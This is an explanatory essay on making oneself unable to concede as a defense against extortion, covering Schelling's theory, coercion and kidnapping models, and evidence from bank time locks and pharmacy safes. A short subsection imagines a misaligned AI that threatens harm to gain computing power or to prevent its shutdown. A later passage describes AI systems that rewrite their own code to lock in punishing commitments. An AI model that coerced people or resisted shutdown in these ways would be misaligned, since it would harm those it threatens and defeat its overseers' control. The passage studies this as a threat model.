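# Making oneself unable to concede as a defense against extortion

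## Why a target that cannot comply may be safe from extortion

One way to guard against extortion is to arrange in advance to be unable to hand over what an extortionist would want. Banks do this with time locks, which keep a vault shut until a set hour. Threatening or harming the cashier cannot get the vault opened any sooner, so a robber who knows about the lock beforehand has little reason to try.

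The robber wants the money but cannot open the vault himself. The cashier can open it but would rather not, so he uses a gun to make refusing worse for her than complying. She opens the vault, and he leaves with the cash. He does not want to shoot her, since that would bring the police and a murder charge. His plan works only if she is able to open the vault. If she cannot, threatening her still exposes him to the risk of arrest and the chance that he ends up having to shoot, but it cannot get him the money.

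The American economist Thomas Schelling gave this idea its classic treatment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). His main concern was nuclear deterrence, but he took his examples from wage talks, traffic, child-rearing and crime. The time lock appears in a footnote to "An Essay on Bargaining", a chapter first published in 1956. The same footnote mentions trucks with signs stating that the driver does not control the alarm and lock.

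*Extortion* is when a *coercer* demands something from a *target* by threatening harm that the coercer would otherwise have no reason to inflict. A *concession* is whatever the target does, gives or refrains from doing to meet the demand. A *commitment* is a step a party takes in advance that removes or penalizes some of its own later options, such as burning the bridge behind one's army or betting that one will stop smoking. *Disabling concession* is a commitment that makes the target unable to concede, as opposed to a promise not to.

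### What the coercer gets out of a threat

In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo holds a prisoner whom he plans to execute. He could also torture the man but has no reason to. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for her brother, Angelo propositions her. She declines, and he threatens to torture her brother unless she submits. Schelling pointed out that torture is as useless to Angelo as before, but threatening it has become valuable because someone is now present who could give him something to prevent it. If the sister had stayed away, or disappeared into the crowd before he spoke, he would have had nobody to threaten.

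In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of a 1966 book, Schelling argued that inflicting suffering gains nothing directly. It works only through what people do to avoid it, so the victim must be able to avoid it by complying. He distinguished coercion, which means making someone give you a thing, from brute force, which means taking it yourself. He also set aside harm done for sport or revenge.

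Disabling concession works only against people who want something that they can get only from the target, and who care more about getting it than about doing harm. A robber who brings explosives can blow the vault door open without the cashier, so her inability to open it gives no protection. A robber who came to take revenge on the bank may shoot her whether or not the door opens.

### Threats, warnings and offers

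A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police would usually do so anyway. Schelling suggested calling this a warning, and keeping "threat" for cases where the speaker would prefer not to carry out the harm when the time comes. If she says she will shoot the trespasser, that is normally a threat in Schelling's sense.

Suppose the trespasser has broken his ankle and cannot leave. The householder still wants him gone, so she still calls the police, and his inability to comply does not protect him. Inability is a defense against threats proper, where the harm serves only to extract the concession, but not against harm that the other side has its own reasons to inflict.

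A coercer would rather not carry out his threat, so he has to give the target a reason to believe it. He can stake his reputation on it, hand the decision to an agent who enjoys violence, or put himself in a position from which he cannot turn back. Both sides can therefore commit, and the order in which they do so matters. If the target has already bound itself, the threat cannot change its behavior. If the coercer has bound himself first, the target's later inability to comply only makes certain that both of them suffer. Schelling remarked that being out of town when the messenger arrives with a threat is no use if the sender is already committed to it.

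Someone who wants compliance can threaten harm for refusing or promise a benefit for complying. Slantchev (2014), in the university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, observed that the maker of a threat bears a burden if it fails, while the maker of a promise bears one if it succeeds. A threat against a target that cannot comply is bound to fail, so the coercer must either carry out harm he does not want or back down in public.

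One drawback of this defense is that someone who cannot hand something over to a blackmailer also cannot sell it to an honest buyer. Schelling noticed this about the compulsory secret ballot, which protects a voter who fears coercion but is a nuisance to one who would happily have sold his vote.

### Demands to act and demands to refrain

A coercer may want the target to do something, such as open a vault or withdraw an army, or not to do something, such as cross a border or testify. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the 1966 book, Schelling coined "compellence" for the first kind of threat and kept "deterrence" for the second. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, since the coercer is content as long as the target doesn't act. A compellent threat needs a deadline, or the target can put off complying forever. The deadline must also leave enough time to comply: "Too little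 time, and compliance becomes impossible".

One can see the time lock as a way to exploit that deadline. The robber has perhaps ten minutes before the police arrive, and the lock prevents the target from complying until it is too late for the robber to benefit.

Taking abilities away from the target does not protect it against a demand to refrain from an act, because it can always comply by doing nothing. It can instead make the act irrevocable before the coercer speaks. Schelling gives the example of a traffic officer with a book of numbered tickets that nobody can erase. If the officer writes down the license number before talking to the driver, the driver has no use for a threat, since the officer can no longer let him off. More generally, Schelling thought that the best defense against this kind of threat was to carry out the act before anybody made the threat.

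### How losing an option can strengthen a bargainer

Having more options can hurt you in bargaining, because the other side decides what to do by predicting what you will do. If you are able to give in, the other side may press you until you do. Extra options rarely, if ever, hurt a person choosing alone, who can ignore the ones he doesn't like. Schelling wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". In his deliberately grotesque examples, a person might escape extortion equally well by drugging his brain, conspicuously isolating himself, getting a court to impound his assets, or breaking the hand he uses to sign checks.

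A small game from Slantchev illustrates the mechanism with numbers. Two players are in a crisis, and each can escalate or hold back. The payoffs are as follows, with Player 1's first in each cell.

| | Player 2 escalates | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 escalates** | −5, −5 | 1, −1 |
| **Player 1 holds back** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each would like to escalate against an opponent who holds back, and mutual escalation is a disaster. If both choose at once, one equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither gains by departing alone) has each of them escalating with probability one fifth. Disaster then happens 4 percent of the time, each player submits 16 percent of the time, and nothing happens in the remaining 64 percent. Player 2's expected payoff is

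0.04 × (−5) + 0.16 × 1 + 0.16 × (−1) + 0.64 × 0 = −0.2.

If Player 2 moves first and destroys its own option of holding back while Player 1 watches, Player 1 knows that Player 2 will escalate. Player 1 then holds back, because that gives it −1 and escalating would give it −5. Player 2 gets 1, instead of the −0.2 it expected before. The original game has two other equilibria, in which one player escalates and the other holds back. Whichever of the three Player 2 expected, it never does worse by removing its option to hold back.

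Burning the bridge helps Player 2 only if Player 1 sees that it is burnt and reacts sensibly, so Slantchev required that the loss of choice be observable and irreversible. If Player 1 misses it and escalates, both get −5, and Player 2 has given up the one move that would have limited its loss. The game is also harsher than the bank's case in one respect, because Player 2 has to escalate, whereas a bank with a time lock only has to leave the door shut.

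Schelling worked mostly without such calculations. Reinhard Selten, who won the economics prize in 1994, later formalized Schelling's ideas about credible threats and limiting one's own options, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2005), a lay summary from the year Schelling shared the prize.

The bargaining essay addresses extortion most directly in a passage about trade talks. Two countries are negotiating their tariffs on cheese and automobiles. One could get a better deal by threatening a purely punitive tariff on a third product, but only if it can bring that product into the talks. If the other country's representatives have no instructions that let them even take notice of other goods, the threat has to wait for another occasion. Protection against extortion, Schelling wrote, depends on "refusal, unavailability, or inability, to negotiate".

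All three words in that sentence concern negotiating, and inability to negotiate is narrower than inability to concede. Negotiators without instructions, for example, may represent a government that could change the tariff tomorrow. In a footnote to the same essay, he added that being unable to do what is demanded may also protect one from an extortionate threat. The bank's time lock is an example, because the cashier can talk to the robber but cannot open the lock.

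### Unwilling, penalized and unable

People who say "we can't give in" may mean that they do not intend to concede, that conceding would seriously harm them, or that they have no means of conceding. The coercer faces a different problem in each case.

Let *D* be what the target would lose by conceding and *H* the harm the coercer threatens, and suppose the target believes the threat.

- An **unwilling** target has declared that it will refuse. Its options are what they were, and when the moment comes it still does better by conceding if *H* is greater than *D*.
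- A **penalized** target has arranged to suffer some further loss *F* if it concedes. It does better by conceding if *H* is greater than *D* + *F*.
- An **unable** target cannot concede, whatever the size of *H*.

If a firm faces a demand for $1 million and would be fined $5 million for paying, conceding would cost it $6 million. A threat of $3 million in damage would no longer make it pay, but a threat of $10 million still would. Schelling observed that a successful threat never has to be carried out, so a coercer can make it as large as he likes, as long as it remains believable. A penalty therefore makes the target harder to coerce, but a large enough credible threat can still succeed. The old English law that made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates had this weakness, because a villager with money in the house could still hand it over and risk prosecution.

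Penalties have a further weakness, which is that the other side can bargain with whoever would collect them. Schelling illustrated this with the sale of a house. A buyer to whom the house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller can find the third person and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer from the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third person collects nothing.

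Unwillingness is in theory the weakest of the three, though it overlaps with penalty when the target values being known to keep its word. A government that has refused ransoms for thirty years loses that reputation by paying one, and the loss works like *F*. Some people really are stubborn enough to accept ruin, but this is difficult to prove. Schelling thought that a sophisticated negotiator would find it hard to look as obstinate as a truly obstinate man, and that true things are generally easier to prove than false ones. A coercer can inspect a lock but not a resolve to refuse. The words "I can't" alone tell him very little, since a frightened cashier who knows the combination would say the same.

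Inability usually applies only to particular people for a particular time. The cashier cannot open the vault tonight, but perhaps the manager or the firm that installed the lock can. An *override* is any procedure that would make a disabled concession possible again. If one exists and the coercer knows of it, the target is back in the penalized position, with *F* equal to the trouble of using the override. The coercer may also demand something else. Schelling imagined a holdup man whose rich victim is carrying no cash, so the robber can profit only by taking a hostage until the money arrives.

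### An AI as the coercer

The same reasoning may apply to an *AI extortionist*, a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) that threatens harm to obtain concessions from people or governments. Such a system might, for example, acquire the means to do grave damage and demand more computing power, or demand that nobody shut it down. A government would have to provide the computing power, so the bank's method could in principle work here too, by leaving nobody able to provide it. To meet the second demand, officials would only have to refrain from acting, so the defense would resemble the traffic ticket, with a shutdown that goes ahead whatever officials decide after they hear the threat. The system's motive matters as much as the robber's did. If the system would benefit from the damage itself, say because it would disable the people able to switch it off,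 then it is issuing a warning in Schelling's sense, and inability to comply does not protect against that.

### The main ways of disabling concession

Physical methods put what the coercer wants out of everyone's reach, as a time lock does. Communicative methods keep the demand from arriving or leave the target unable to prove that it complied. Delegation leaves the coercer facing someone with no authority to yield. Legal methods use courts and statutes to take away the target's power to pay, for instance by freezing the assets that would fund a ransom. A law that only punishes payment leaves the target able to pay.

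## When inability deters: the conditions and a worked calculation

Few of these methods make concession impossible. A lock can fail, and a court can lift a freeze. A robber may also not believe the sign on the truck. Whether an extortionist goes ahead depends on the *concession probability*, or *p*, which is his estimate of the chance that the target will concede. How low *p* must be to deter him depends on what he stands to gain and what he would lose by making the threat.

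### The coercer's calculation

Suppose the prize is worth *G* to the coercer. Making the threat costs him *c*, mostly in preparation and the risk of arrest. If the target concedes, he takes the prize and does no harm. If the target refuses, he carries out the threat with probability *q*, which costs him a further *k*. His average gain from threatening is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*qk* − *c*

and this is positive only if

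*p* > (*c* + *qk*) / (*G* + *qk*).

Suppose a robber is after a prize worth 100 units. The attempt costs him 5, hurting the cashier would cost him another 10, and there is an even chance that he would hurt her if she refused. The right-hand side is (5 + 5) / (100 + 5), or about 9.5 percent. If he thinks his chance of getting the vault open is lower than that, he does better not to try. The bank therefore doesn't have to convince him completely that the lock is real. Even if he thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it's fake, the robbery isn't worth attempting.

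If someone emails threats to strangers, and each threat costs 0.1 to make and 0.2 to carry out, the threshold for the same prize falls to about 0.2 percent. One paying victim in 500 then covers the cost of threatening all of them. A larger prize also lowers the threshold, as the table shows.

| | *G* | *c* | *k* | *q* | Threatening pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber | 100 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5% |
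| Robber who always carries out the threat | 100 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 13.6% |
| Robber who only bluffs | 100 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5% |
| Robber with a tenfold prize | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| Cheap threat | 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Cheap threat with a tenfold prize | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.02% |

If the coercer loses little by making a threat, or the prize is very large, inability to concede deters only if it is nearly complete and the coercer is nearly certain of it.

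A coercer usually gains by making the harm more certain when the target can comply, because the target is then more likely to give in. This does not work when the target cannot comply: raising *q* from 0.5 to 1 raises the robber's threshold from 9.5 to 13.6 percent but does not make the cashier any more able to open the vault.

The coercer also chooses how much to demand. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, modeled this as an ultimatum that the target either accepts or rejects by fighting a costly war that either side may win. A larger demand gains the coercer more if the target accepts, but the target is more likely to refuse it. Sechser concluded that militarily powerful coercers make riskier demands, and that coercers moderate their demands when they think the target is resolute. The inequality above gives a similar result for power, since a coercer who loses little by carrying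 out his threat has a low *k* and can tolerate more refusals.

A target that has locked away only its most valuable things may therefore face a smaller demand. Suppose the vault is shut but the till holds cash worth 10. The robber's threshold for that prize is 10/15, or about 67 percent. If he is 90 percent sure that the cashier will hand it over, the robbery is still worthwhile.

So far the robber's alternative has been to stay at home and gain nothing. If another bank would bring him an average profit of 20, he will only rob this one if he expects to make more than that, and the threshold rises from 9.5 to about 29 percent. An imperfect lock is then enough to protect the first bank, but the robber goes to the second one instead. Terrorists seem to respond to obstacles similarly. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, reported that when airports installed metal detectors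 in January 1973, terrorists immediately switched from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping.

### The target's calculation

A target that makes itself unable to concede is less likely to be threatened but worse off if a threat comes anyway. As before, let *D* be what the target would lose by conceding and *H* the harm threatened. Let *t* be the chance of a threat if the target can still concede, and *t*′ the chance if it has bound itself.

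A target that can concede, and always does, loses *tD* on average. A target that cannot concede loses *t*′*qH*, because the coercer carries out the threat with probability *q*. Leaving aside whatever the binding itself costs to set up and live with, it pays only if

*t*′ < *tD* / (*qH*).

If the chance of a threat is 20 percent and the target loses 100 by conceding, the unbound target loses 20 on average. If the threatened harm is 10,000 and the coercer carries it out half the time, the bound target loses an average of 5,000 per threat. Binding therefore reduces the target's average loss only if it lowers the chance of a threat below 20/5,000, or 0.4 percent, which means preventing more than 98 percent of the threats that would otherwise have come.

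Over a thousand such periods, an unbound target would receive about 200 threats and pay 100 each time, losing 20,000 in total. A bound target at the break-even point would receive four threats, and coercers would carry out two of them, each causing a loss of 10,000. The totals are the same, but a target that could not survive a single loss of 10,000 should want its chance of being threatened in any period to be well below 0.4 percent.

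Binding matters only when the expected harm from refusing, *qH*, is greater than the demand, *D*. If the threatened harm were 150 and the coercer carried it out half the time, the target would lose 75 on average by refusing and 100 by conceding, so it would refuse even without binding itself. When binding does matter, the target would prefer to concede once threatened, so by binding itself it is betting that the threat will not come.

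This makes partial precautions dangerous. Suppose a target's precautions lower *p* from 80 percent to 1 percent. The robber in the table gives up, but the sender of cheap threats does not, because his threshold is 0.2 percent. If all threats come from senders like him, the target still faces a 20 percent chance of one and can now almost never satisfy it. The target's average loss rises from 20 to about 990.

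### When one concession leads to another

These figures assume that the coercer takes his 100 and never comes back. If there is an 80 percent chance after each payment that he demands the same amount again, the target can expect to pay five times, so giving in to the first threat costs 500 on average. The unbound target's average loss then rises from 20 to 100, and binding is worthwhile as long as the remaining chance of a threat is below 2 percent, instead of 0.4 percent. If he were 98 percent likely to return each time, the target could expect to pay fifty times, for a total of 5,000. Refusing would cost the same on average, so the target would no longer have a reason to concede.

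Repetition also makes the target more attractive to the coercer. If he expects to collect 100 five times, and each later demand costs him 5 to make, the first concession is worth about 480 to him. His threshold falls from 9.5 to about 2 percent. The target therefore has to bind itself more thoroughly, though it also has more to gain from doing so.

A concession can also encourage other coercers. In a 1983 model described by Sandler and Arce, terrorists estimate what a government will concede from what it has conceded in the past. Schelling thought that conceding does further damage if the target has claimed to be committed, because the other side will then doubt any later claim. A firm that says it cannot pay, and then pays, will find it harder to convince anyone the next time.

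### Four conditions on the inability

The defense works only if the inability is real, the coercer sees it, it is in place before he commits himself, and he knows of no override.

A pretended inability may lower *p* just as much for a while, but it tends to fail under pressure. If the cashier knows the combination and the robber starts hurting her, she will probably use it. Word then gets around that this bank's cashiers can open the vault. Coercers also look for such weaknesses. In the autumn of 1939, when Stalin was demanding territory from Finland, Soviet negotiators pointed to a map and asked repeatedly, "would you perhaps give up this island?" According to Sechser, the Finns saw at once what the question was for and refused to play along.

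Even a real inability protects the target only if the coercer believes in it. His *p* is the probability he assigns to the target being able to comply, multiplied by the probability that an able target would give in. If coercers think that four out of five able targets would give in, the robber in the table stays away once he is about 88 percent sure that the lock is genuine. The sender of easily made threats has to be about 99.75 percent sure that the target can't comply before he is deterred.

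That much certainty is difficult to produce. *The Price of a Life*, a book chapter on ransom bargaining, describes kidnappers who release a hostage only when they think they have extracted the largest ransom they can get. To convince them that it has no money left, the hostage's side has to send signals that are psychologically hard to send. But preventing the kidnapping would have required convincing the kidnappers before they chose a victim.

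Timing affects the coercer's calculation even before he is irrevocably committed. A robber who learns of the time lock only at the counter has already spent his 5 on preparation and risk. He can't get it back, so he compares only what lies ahead, and his threshold drops from 9.5 to about 4.8 percent. If he has also made himself unable to back down, then by binding itself the target would turn a loss of 100 into a certain loss of 10,000, with the figures above.

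An override that the coercer knows about raises *p* again. A false rumor of an override also attracts threats, but the target has no override to use to end them. A secret override leaves deterrence intact until someone discovers it, which may happen the first time the target uses it.

### When both sides bind themselves

Schelling explored the timing problem with an imaginary culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer and a seller bargain over a house that is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. If they are face to face, whoever first names a price and says the words wins, because the other can only accept or refuse the offer.

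Suppose they bargain by letter, and an oath binds the writer when he signs it, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer may swear to pay no more than $16,000 while the seller's letter, swearing to accept no less than $19,000, is already in the mail. Both are then bound to incompatible prices, and there is no sale even though one would have benefited both. Before signing, each has to consider that the other may already have signed.

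In extortion, the same accident does more harm than a lost sale. Suppose a gang commits itself to blowing up a warehouse unless the owner pays. On the same day, unaware of this, the owner locks all his money in a trust for a year. The gang gets nothing and has to carry out an attack it didn't want, and the owner loses the warehouse.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might bargain, described a general form of the problem, involving agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore whether someone's bad behavior created their situation. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves unless they worry enough about their reputation. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does, and if two of them commit without knowing about the other's commitment, the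 result can be a disaster for both. Kokotajlo compared this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each wants to be the first to throw out the steering wheel, but the worst outcome is for both to do it at the same moment.

Going "first" here means deciding before learning what the other agent has done, and clock time matters only indirectly. An agent that decides this way cannot be swayed by what the other has done, so each has a reason to commit early, before it has thought much about the consequences. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems separately change themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They have adopted different formulas for a fair bargain, so a demand that one considers reasonable is bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war.

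An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo answered that the pressure to go first pushes them to choose before they have worked out which commitments are better. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replied that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system could do it by altering its own code, and might be harder to retaliate against. He labeled the essay "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held" and ended it by saying he wasn't certain the problem was big.

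By contrast, two banks with time locks can coexist indefinitely. The danger arises only if a coercer has committed himself to doing harm whether or not the target can comply.

An extortionist might deliberately carry out threats against people who can't concede, to discourage others from making themselves unable to. A gang could announce that it will burn down any shop whose owner has locked his money away. But each fire would cost the gang *k* and bring in nothing, so the policy is profitable only if shopkeepers hear of it in time and keep their money within reach. If most of them have already locked it away, carrying out the threat would be expensive.

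### Selten's kidnapping game

In a bank robbery, the threat and the refusal may be over in minutes, but a kidnapper has time to bargain, and it is less obvious why anyone should believe he will kill a hostage. Selten (1976) modeled this problem as a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family in *A simple game model of kidnapping*. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) restated and extended his model in *Kidnapping model*.

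The kidnapper first decides whether to take a hostage. If he does, he names a ransom, and the family offers that amount or less. He then either accepts the offer and releases the hostage or kills the hostage. Finally, the police either catch him or don't. If they catch him after a release, the family gets its money back. One solves such a game by working backwards from the last decision, asking at each step what the player would then prefer.

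Killing the hostage brings the kidnapper no money and, if the police catch him, a punishment at least as severe. In Selten's version the police are equally likely to catch him either way, so he always does better by releasing the hostage, however small the offer. A family that was sure he would act on this could offer nothing. Selten therefore assumed that a low offer might provoke the kidnapper into killing the hostage against his own interest, with probability

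*a* × (1 − offer/demand),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. Paying in full removes this danger, and offering nothing leaves it at *a*. The threat gets all its force from the chance that he will behave irrationally.

Let *W* be the money value the family puts on avoiding the hostage's death and *s* the chance that the police catch the kidnapper. The highest ransom that the family will pay in full, which is also the best demand for the kidnapper to make, is

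*a* / (1 + *a*) × *W* / (1 − *s*).

If *a* is 0.5, *W* is $900,000 and *s* is 0.25, this comes to $400,000. Since the family has a one in four chance of recovering the money, paying costs it $300,000 on average. Offering nothing would give the hostage an even chance of dying, an expected loss of $450,000. The crime is worth $300,000 to the kidnapper, minus the punishment multiplied by the chance of capture. He gains from it as long as he values avoiding the punishment at less than $1.2 million.

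In this game, if better policing raises the chance of capture from 25 to 50 percent, the kidnapper's best demand rises from $400,000 to $600,000, because the family is more likely to get its money back and so is willing to pay more. His average takings stay at $300,000, so he is worse off only because he is more likely to be punished.

If a family cannot pay, the kidnapper gets no ransom. He still risks punishment and may kill a hostage for nothing, so every part of his payoff is negative. He therefore does not kidnap if he knows in advance that the family cannot pay. If he finds out only after the kidnapping, the hostage has a 50% chance of dying, because the formula depends on how much the family offers, regardless of its reason.

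Iqbal and colleagues changed one assumption by letting the chance of capture depend on whether the hostage survives. If the police try harder after a killing, releasing the hostage is still the kidnapper's best choice. If he were more likely to be caught after a release, for instance because the hostage could identify him, release might no longer be his best choice. A hostage whose family cannot pay would then be in danger even if the kidnapper kept his temper.

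### Why a pledge unravels once there is a hostage

Governments have usually relied on a *no-concessions policy*, in which they declare that they will refuse demands but remain able to concede. The American policy dates from a 1973 hostage-taking in Khartoum, according to RAND, a research institute. The Black September group demanded, among other things, the release of Sirhan Sirhan, Robert Kennedy's assassin.

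The reasoning behind such a policy is that terrorists will stop taking hostages once they know they can get nothing for them. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to ask when a government would want to commit in advance to refusing. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects whether an attempt to seize hostages succeeds. The terrorists then decide whether to attack, given their chances of capturing someone and of getting their demands met. If they capture someone, the government either gives in or refuses.

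The government doesn't know beforehand how much harm a refusal will do, because that depends on who the hostages are. If terrorists seize someone important enough, refusing may do more harm than giving in, and the government will regret its pledge. Economists call such a policy *time-inconsistent* because following it is no longer the best choice when the time comes, even though announcing it was.

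Suppose a government would lose 100 by conceding and another 200 in reputation by breaking its word. It will refuse whenever it expects to lose less than 300 by refusing. If one hostage-taking in ten involves people whose loss it counts as more than 300, it will concede one time in ten. That makes *p* 10 percent, just above the 9.5 percent at which threats became worth making in the first example. Terrorists can also choose whom to seize, which raises *p* further.

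If guards foil half of all attempts before the attackers capture anyone, and a foiled attempt still costs the attackers 5, the threshold rises from 9.5 to about 14 percent. A pledge that holds nine times out of ten is then enough to deter them.

Governments with firm public policies against concessions have given way. Sandler and Arce cited the Reagan administration, which traded arms in 1985 and 1986 for the release of Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen. They also cited Israel, which was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in May 1974.

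They argued that to prevent this, a government has to lose the discretion to go back on its policy, perhaps through a constitutional amendment or a punishment for conceding. A punishment works like the penalty *F* described earlier, so the government would hold out over more hostages but not all of them.

### Coercers who want something besides the concession

All of this assumes that the coercer gains only if the target concedes. Sandler and Arce listed this as one of four assumptions behind the case for a no-negotiation policy. The others are that the pledge is credible, that neither side lacks relevant information, and that the government spends enough on protection to keep terrorists from capturing anyone. They considered all four doubtful in practice. In a later survey, *Terrorism*, they put the number of unstated assumptions at five or more and wrote that they seldom hold.

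A hostage-taking can bring a group publicity whatever the government does, and some groups also value martyrdom. Suppose the robber from the first example is a militant, and that attention is worth *m* to him whether or not anyone concedes. It offsets his costs, so the threat now pays if

*p* > (*c* + *qk* − *m*) / (*G* + *qk*).

With *m* at 4, his threshold falls from 9.5 to 5.7 percent, so inability can still deter him but has to be more complete. If *m* exceeds 10, he gains on average even if he is certain that nobody can give him anything. Mohr and Schmidt-Mohr (1997), in *On the Rationality of Kidnaps, Blackguards, and Hostages*, likewise noted that committing in advance not to concede is not necessarily a cure-all, because publicity or martyrdom may be reason enough to attack.

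## Time locks, split keys and destroyed assets

A bank can make itself physically unable to concede by fitting its vault with a time lock, a clock fixed to the inside of the door. At closing time the banker winds the clock for the number of hours until the vault should next open. A piece of metal blocks the bolts until those hours have passed, so even the correct combination won't open the door before then. Nobody outside can reset the clock, because it is behind the closed door.

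### Why banks bought time locks

Banks needed time locks partly because their other locks had become so good. According to *A brief history of the time lock industry*, by the 1870s few burglars could open a safe before the owner arrived in the morning, so they kidnapped people who knew the combination. A 1938 newspaper article in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, describes burglars finding out who set the combination, following him home, breaking in after midnight and burning his feet with a lamp until he revealed it.

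The American locksmith James Sargent wrote in a patent application that burglars "sometimes force the single holder of the combination" to go to the bank and open the vault. His first solution, patented in December 1868 and recorded in the collection of the Hagley Museum, was a design with two combination locks. If two people knew one combination each, burglars would have to bring both people.

In 1873 Sargent built a time lock from lock parts and two kitchen clocks. He fitted it himself to the vault of the First National Bank in Morrison, Illinois, on May 26, 1874, and the bank used it for nearly forty years, according to *The origins of the S&G time lock* by Safeguard Safes, a safe dealer. That account calls it the first time lock on a bank vault. Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks* traces time locks back to at least 1831 and adds that bankers disliked a lock that kept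 them out as well. Kidnappings of bank managers in the late 1860s changed their minds. *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York* claims only that Sargent's company sold the first time lock produced commercially on a large scale.

A little over two years after the Morrison installation, time locks were familiar enough for a cashier to bluff with one. When robbers raided the bank in Northfield, Minnesota, in 1876, the acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, insisted that he could not open the safe because of its time lock. The safe was unlocked, but the robbers believed him and never tried it. They left with $26.70 while $15,000 lay in the vault, according to *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, a history by the OCC, an American bank regulator. They also murdered Heywood. His story saved the money, but the robbers heard it too late for it to deter the raid.

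Lock makers and collectors credit time locks with ending the kidnappings, but they offer anecdotes instead of counts. Better evidence comes from similar devices in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries.

### Why a few minutes can be enough

Shops need to open their safes during the day, so many use time-delay safes instead. These stay shut for a set period after staff enter the correct combination. Rules for Ontario pharmacies prohibit override codes, keys and any other way around the delay, according to the Ontario Association of Chiefs of Police.

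Staff can still open a time-delay safe for a robber, but the robber has to wait, which gives the police more time to arrive. Before British Columbia introduced these safes, the average pharmacy robbery there took less than two minutes, and some took under 35 seconds, according to Abbotsford News' *Pharmacies ordered to use drug safes after surge in robberies*.

Suppose a pharmacist presses a silent alarm, and the police are equally likely to arrive at any moment between 4 and 14 minutes later. The drugs are worth 100 to the robber, and being arrested would cost him 200. If he is out in two minutes, he gets away with the full 100. A five-minute delay keeps him there for seven minutes, and the police arrive first 30 percent of the time. His average gain is then

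0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10.

With a ten-minute delay, the robber is there for twelve minutes. The police arrive before he leaves 80 percent of the time, and he loses 140 on average.

A time lock's delay has to be long compared with the time help takes to arrive. Five minutes achieves little in a village an hour from the nearest police station, or against a robber who has cut the alarm. The delay also deters only a coercer for whom waiting is risky, such as a robber in a shop, and may not deter a piece of software.

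### Pharmacies and betting shops

British Columbia began requiring pharmacies to keep narcotics in time-delay safes in September 2015. Pharmacies had reported 39 robberies in 2014 and 41 in the first eight and a half months of 2015. They reported 8 between the launch and the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *DrugSafeBC Update*. The Ontario Association of Chiefs of Police reports that robberies fell from 36 in 2013/2014 to 2 in 2016/2017.

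The province's new rules also covered cameras, alarms and warning signs, so the safes may not explain the whole fall in robberies. Martin Andresen, a criminologist at Simon Fraser University, evaluated the measures in 2018 and found strong evidence linking them to the fall, according to the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *An evaluation of bylaw and policy changes on pharmacy robberies*. In Vancouver, monthly robberies dropped by about 83 percent after allowing for trend and season, although they seem to have begun falling in 2014. On Vancouver Island, where pharmacy robberies were rare, the statistics showed no effect.

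Pharmacy robberies also fell in other Canadian cities. Alberta gave existing pharmacies until July 2022 to install the safes. Calgary had 89 pharmacy robberies in 2021, 58 in 2022 and 3 in 2023 up to late September, according to the Alberta College of Pharmacy (2023). Toronto had 49 in 2021, 123 in 2022 and 94 in 2023. Global News (2024) reported 10 so far in 2024, compared with 60 by the same date in 2023. Regulators tend to act when robberies are unusually frequent, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway. But such steep declines in three provinces, each soon after the safes arrived, are unlikely to be a coincidence.

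An older study, Clarke and McGrath's *Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops* (1990), has the advantage of comparing protected premises with others over ten years. It counts armed robberies of Victoria's state-run betting shops, of which there were about 430 throughout the period. The shops introduced time-lock cash boxes in late 1980, a limit of A$500 in each cash drawer in late 1981, and time locks on their main safes in late 1987. Notices at the entrances advertised these measures.

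| Year | Betting shops | Banks | All commercial premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 40 | 35 | 303 |
| 1980 | 47 | 44 | 343 |
| 1981 | 20 | 40 | 273 |
| 1983 | 11 | 104 | 400 |
| 1986 | 10 | 81 | 400 |
| 1987 | 28 | 129 | 437 |
| 1988 | 14 | 61 | 262 |

In the year after the cash boxes arrived, betting-shop robberies fell by 57 percent, while robberies of all commercial premises fell by 20 percent. Betting-shop robberies then stayed low as bank robberies more than doubled. The effect of the main safes is harder to judge, because betting-shop and bank robberies both halved in 1988. In the first half of 1989 there was only one betting-shop robbery, which netted A$5. Clarke and McGrath suggested that criminals may have taken a while to hear about the new safes.

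They also estimated whether the cash boxes were worth the expense. If betting-shop robberies had followed the pattern at other premises and robbers had gone on taking as much as in 1979 and 1980, the shops would have lost about A$771,000 from 1981 through 1986. The shops actually lost about A$157,000. The boxes cost A$360,000, so the net saving was roughly A$250,000.

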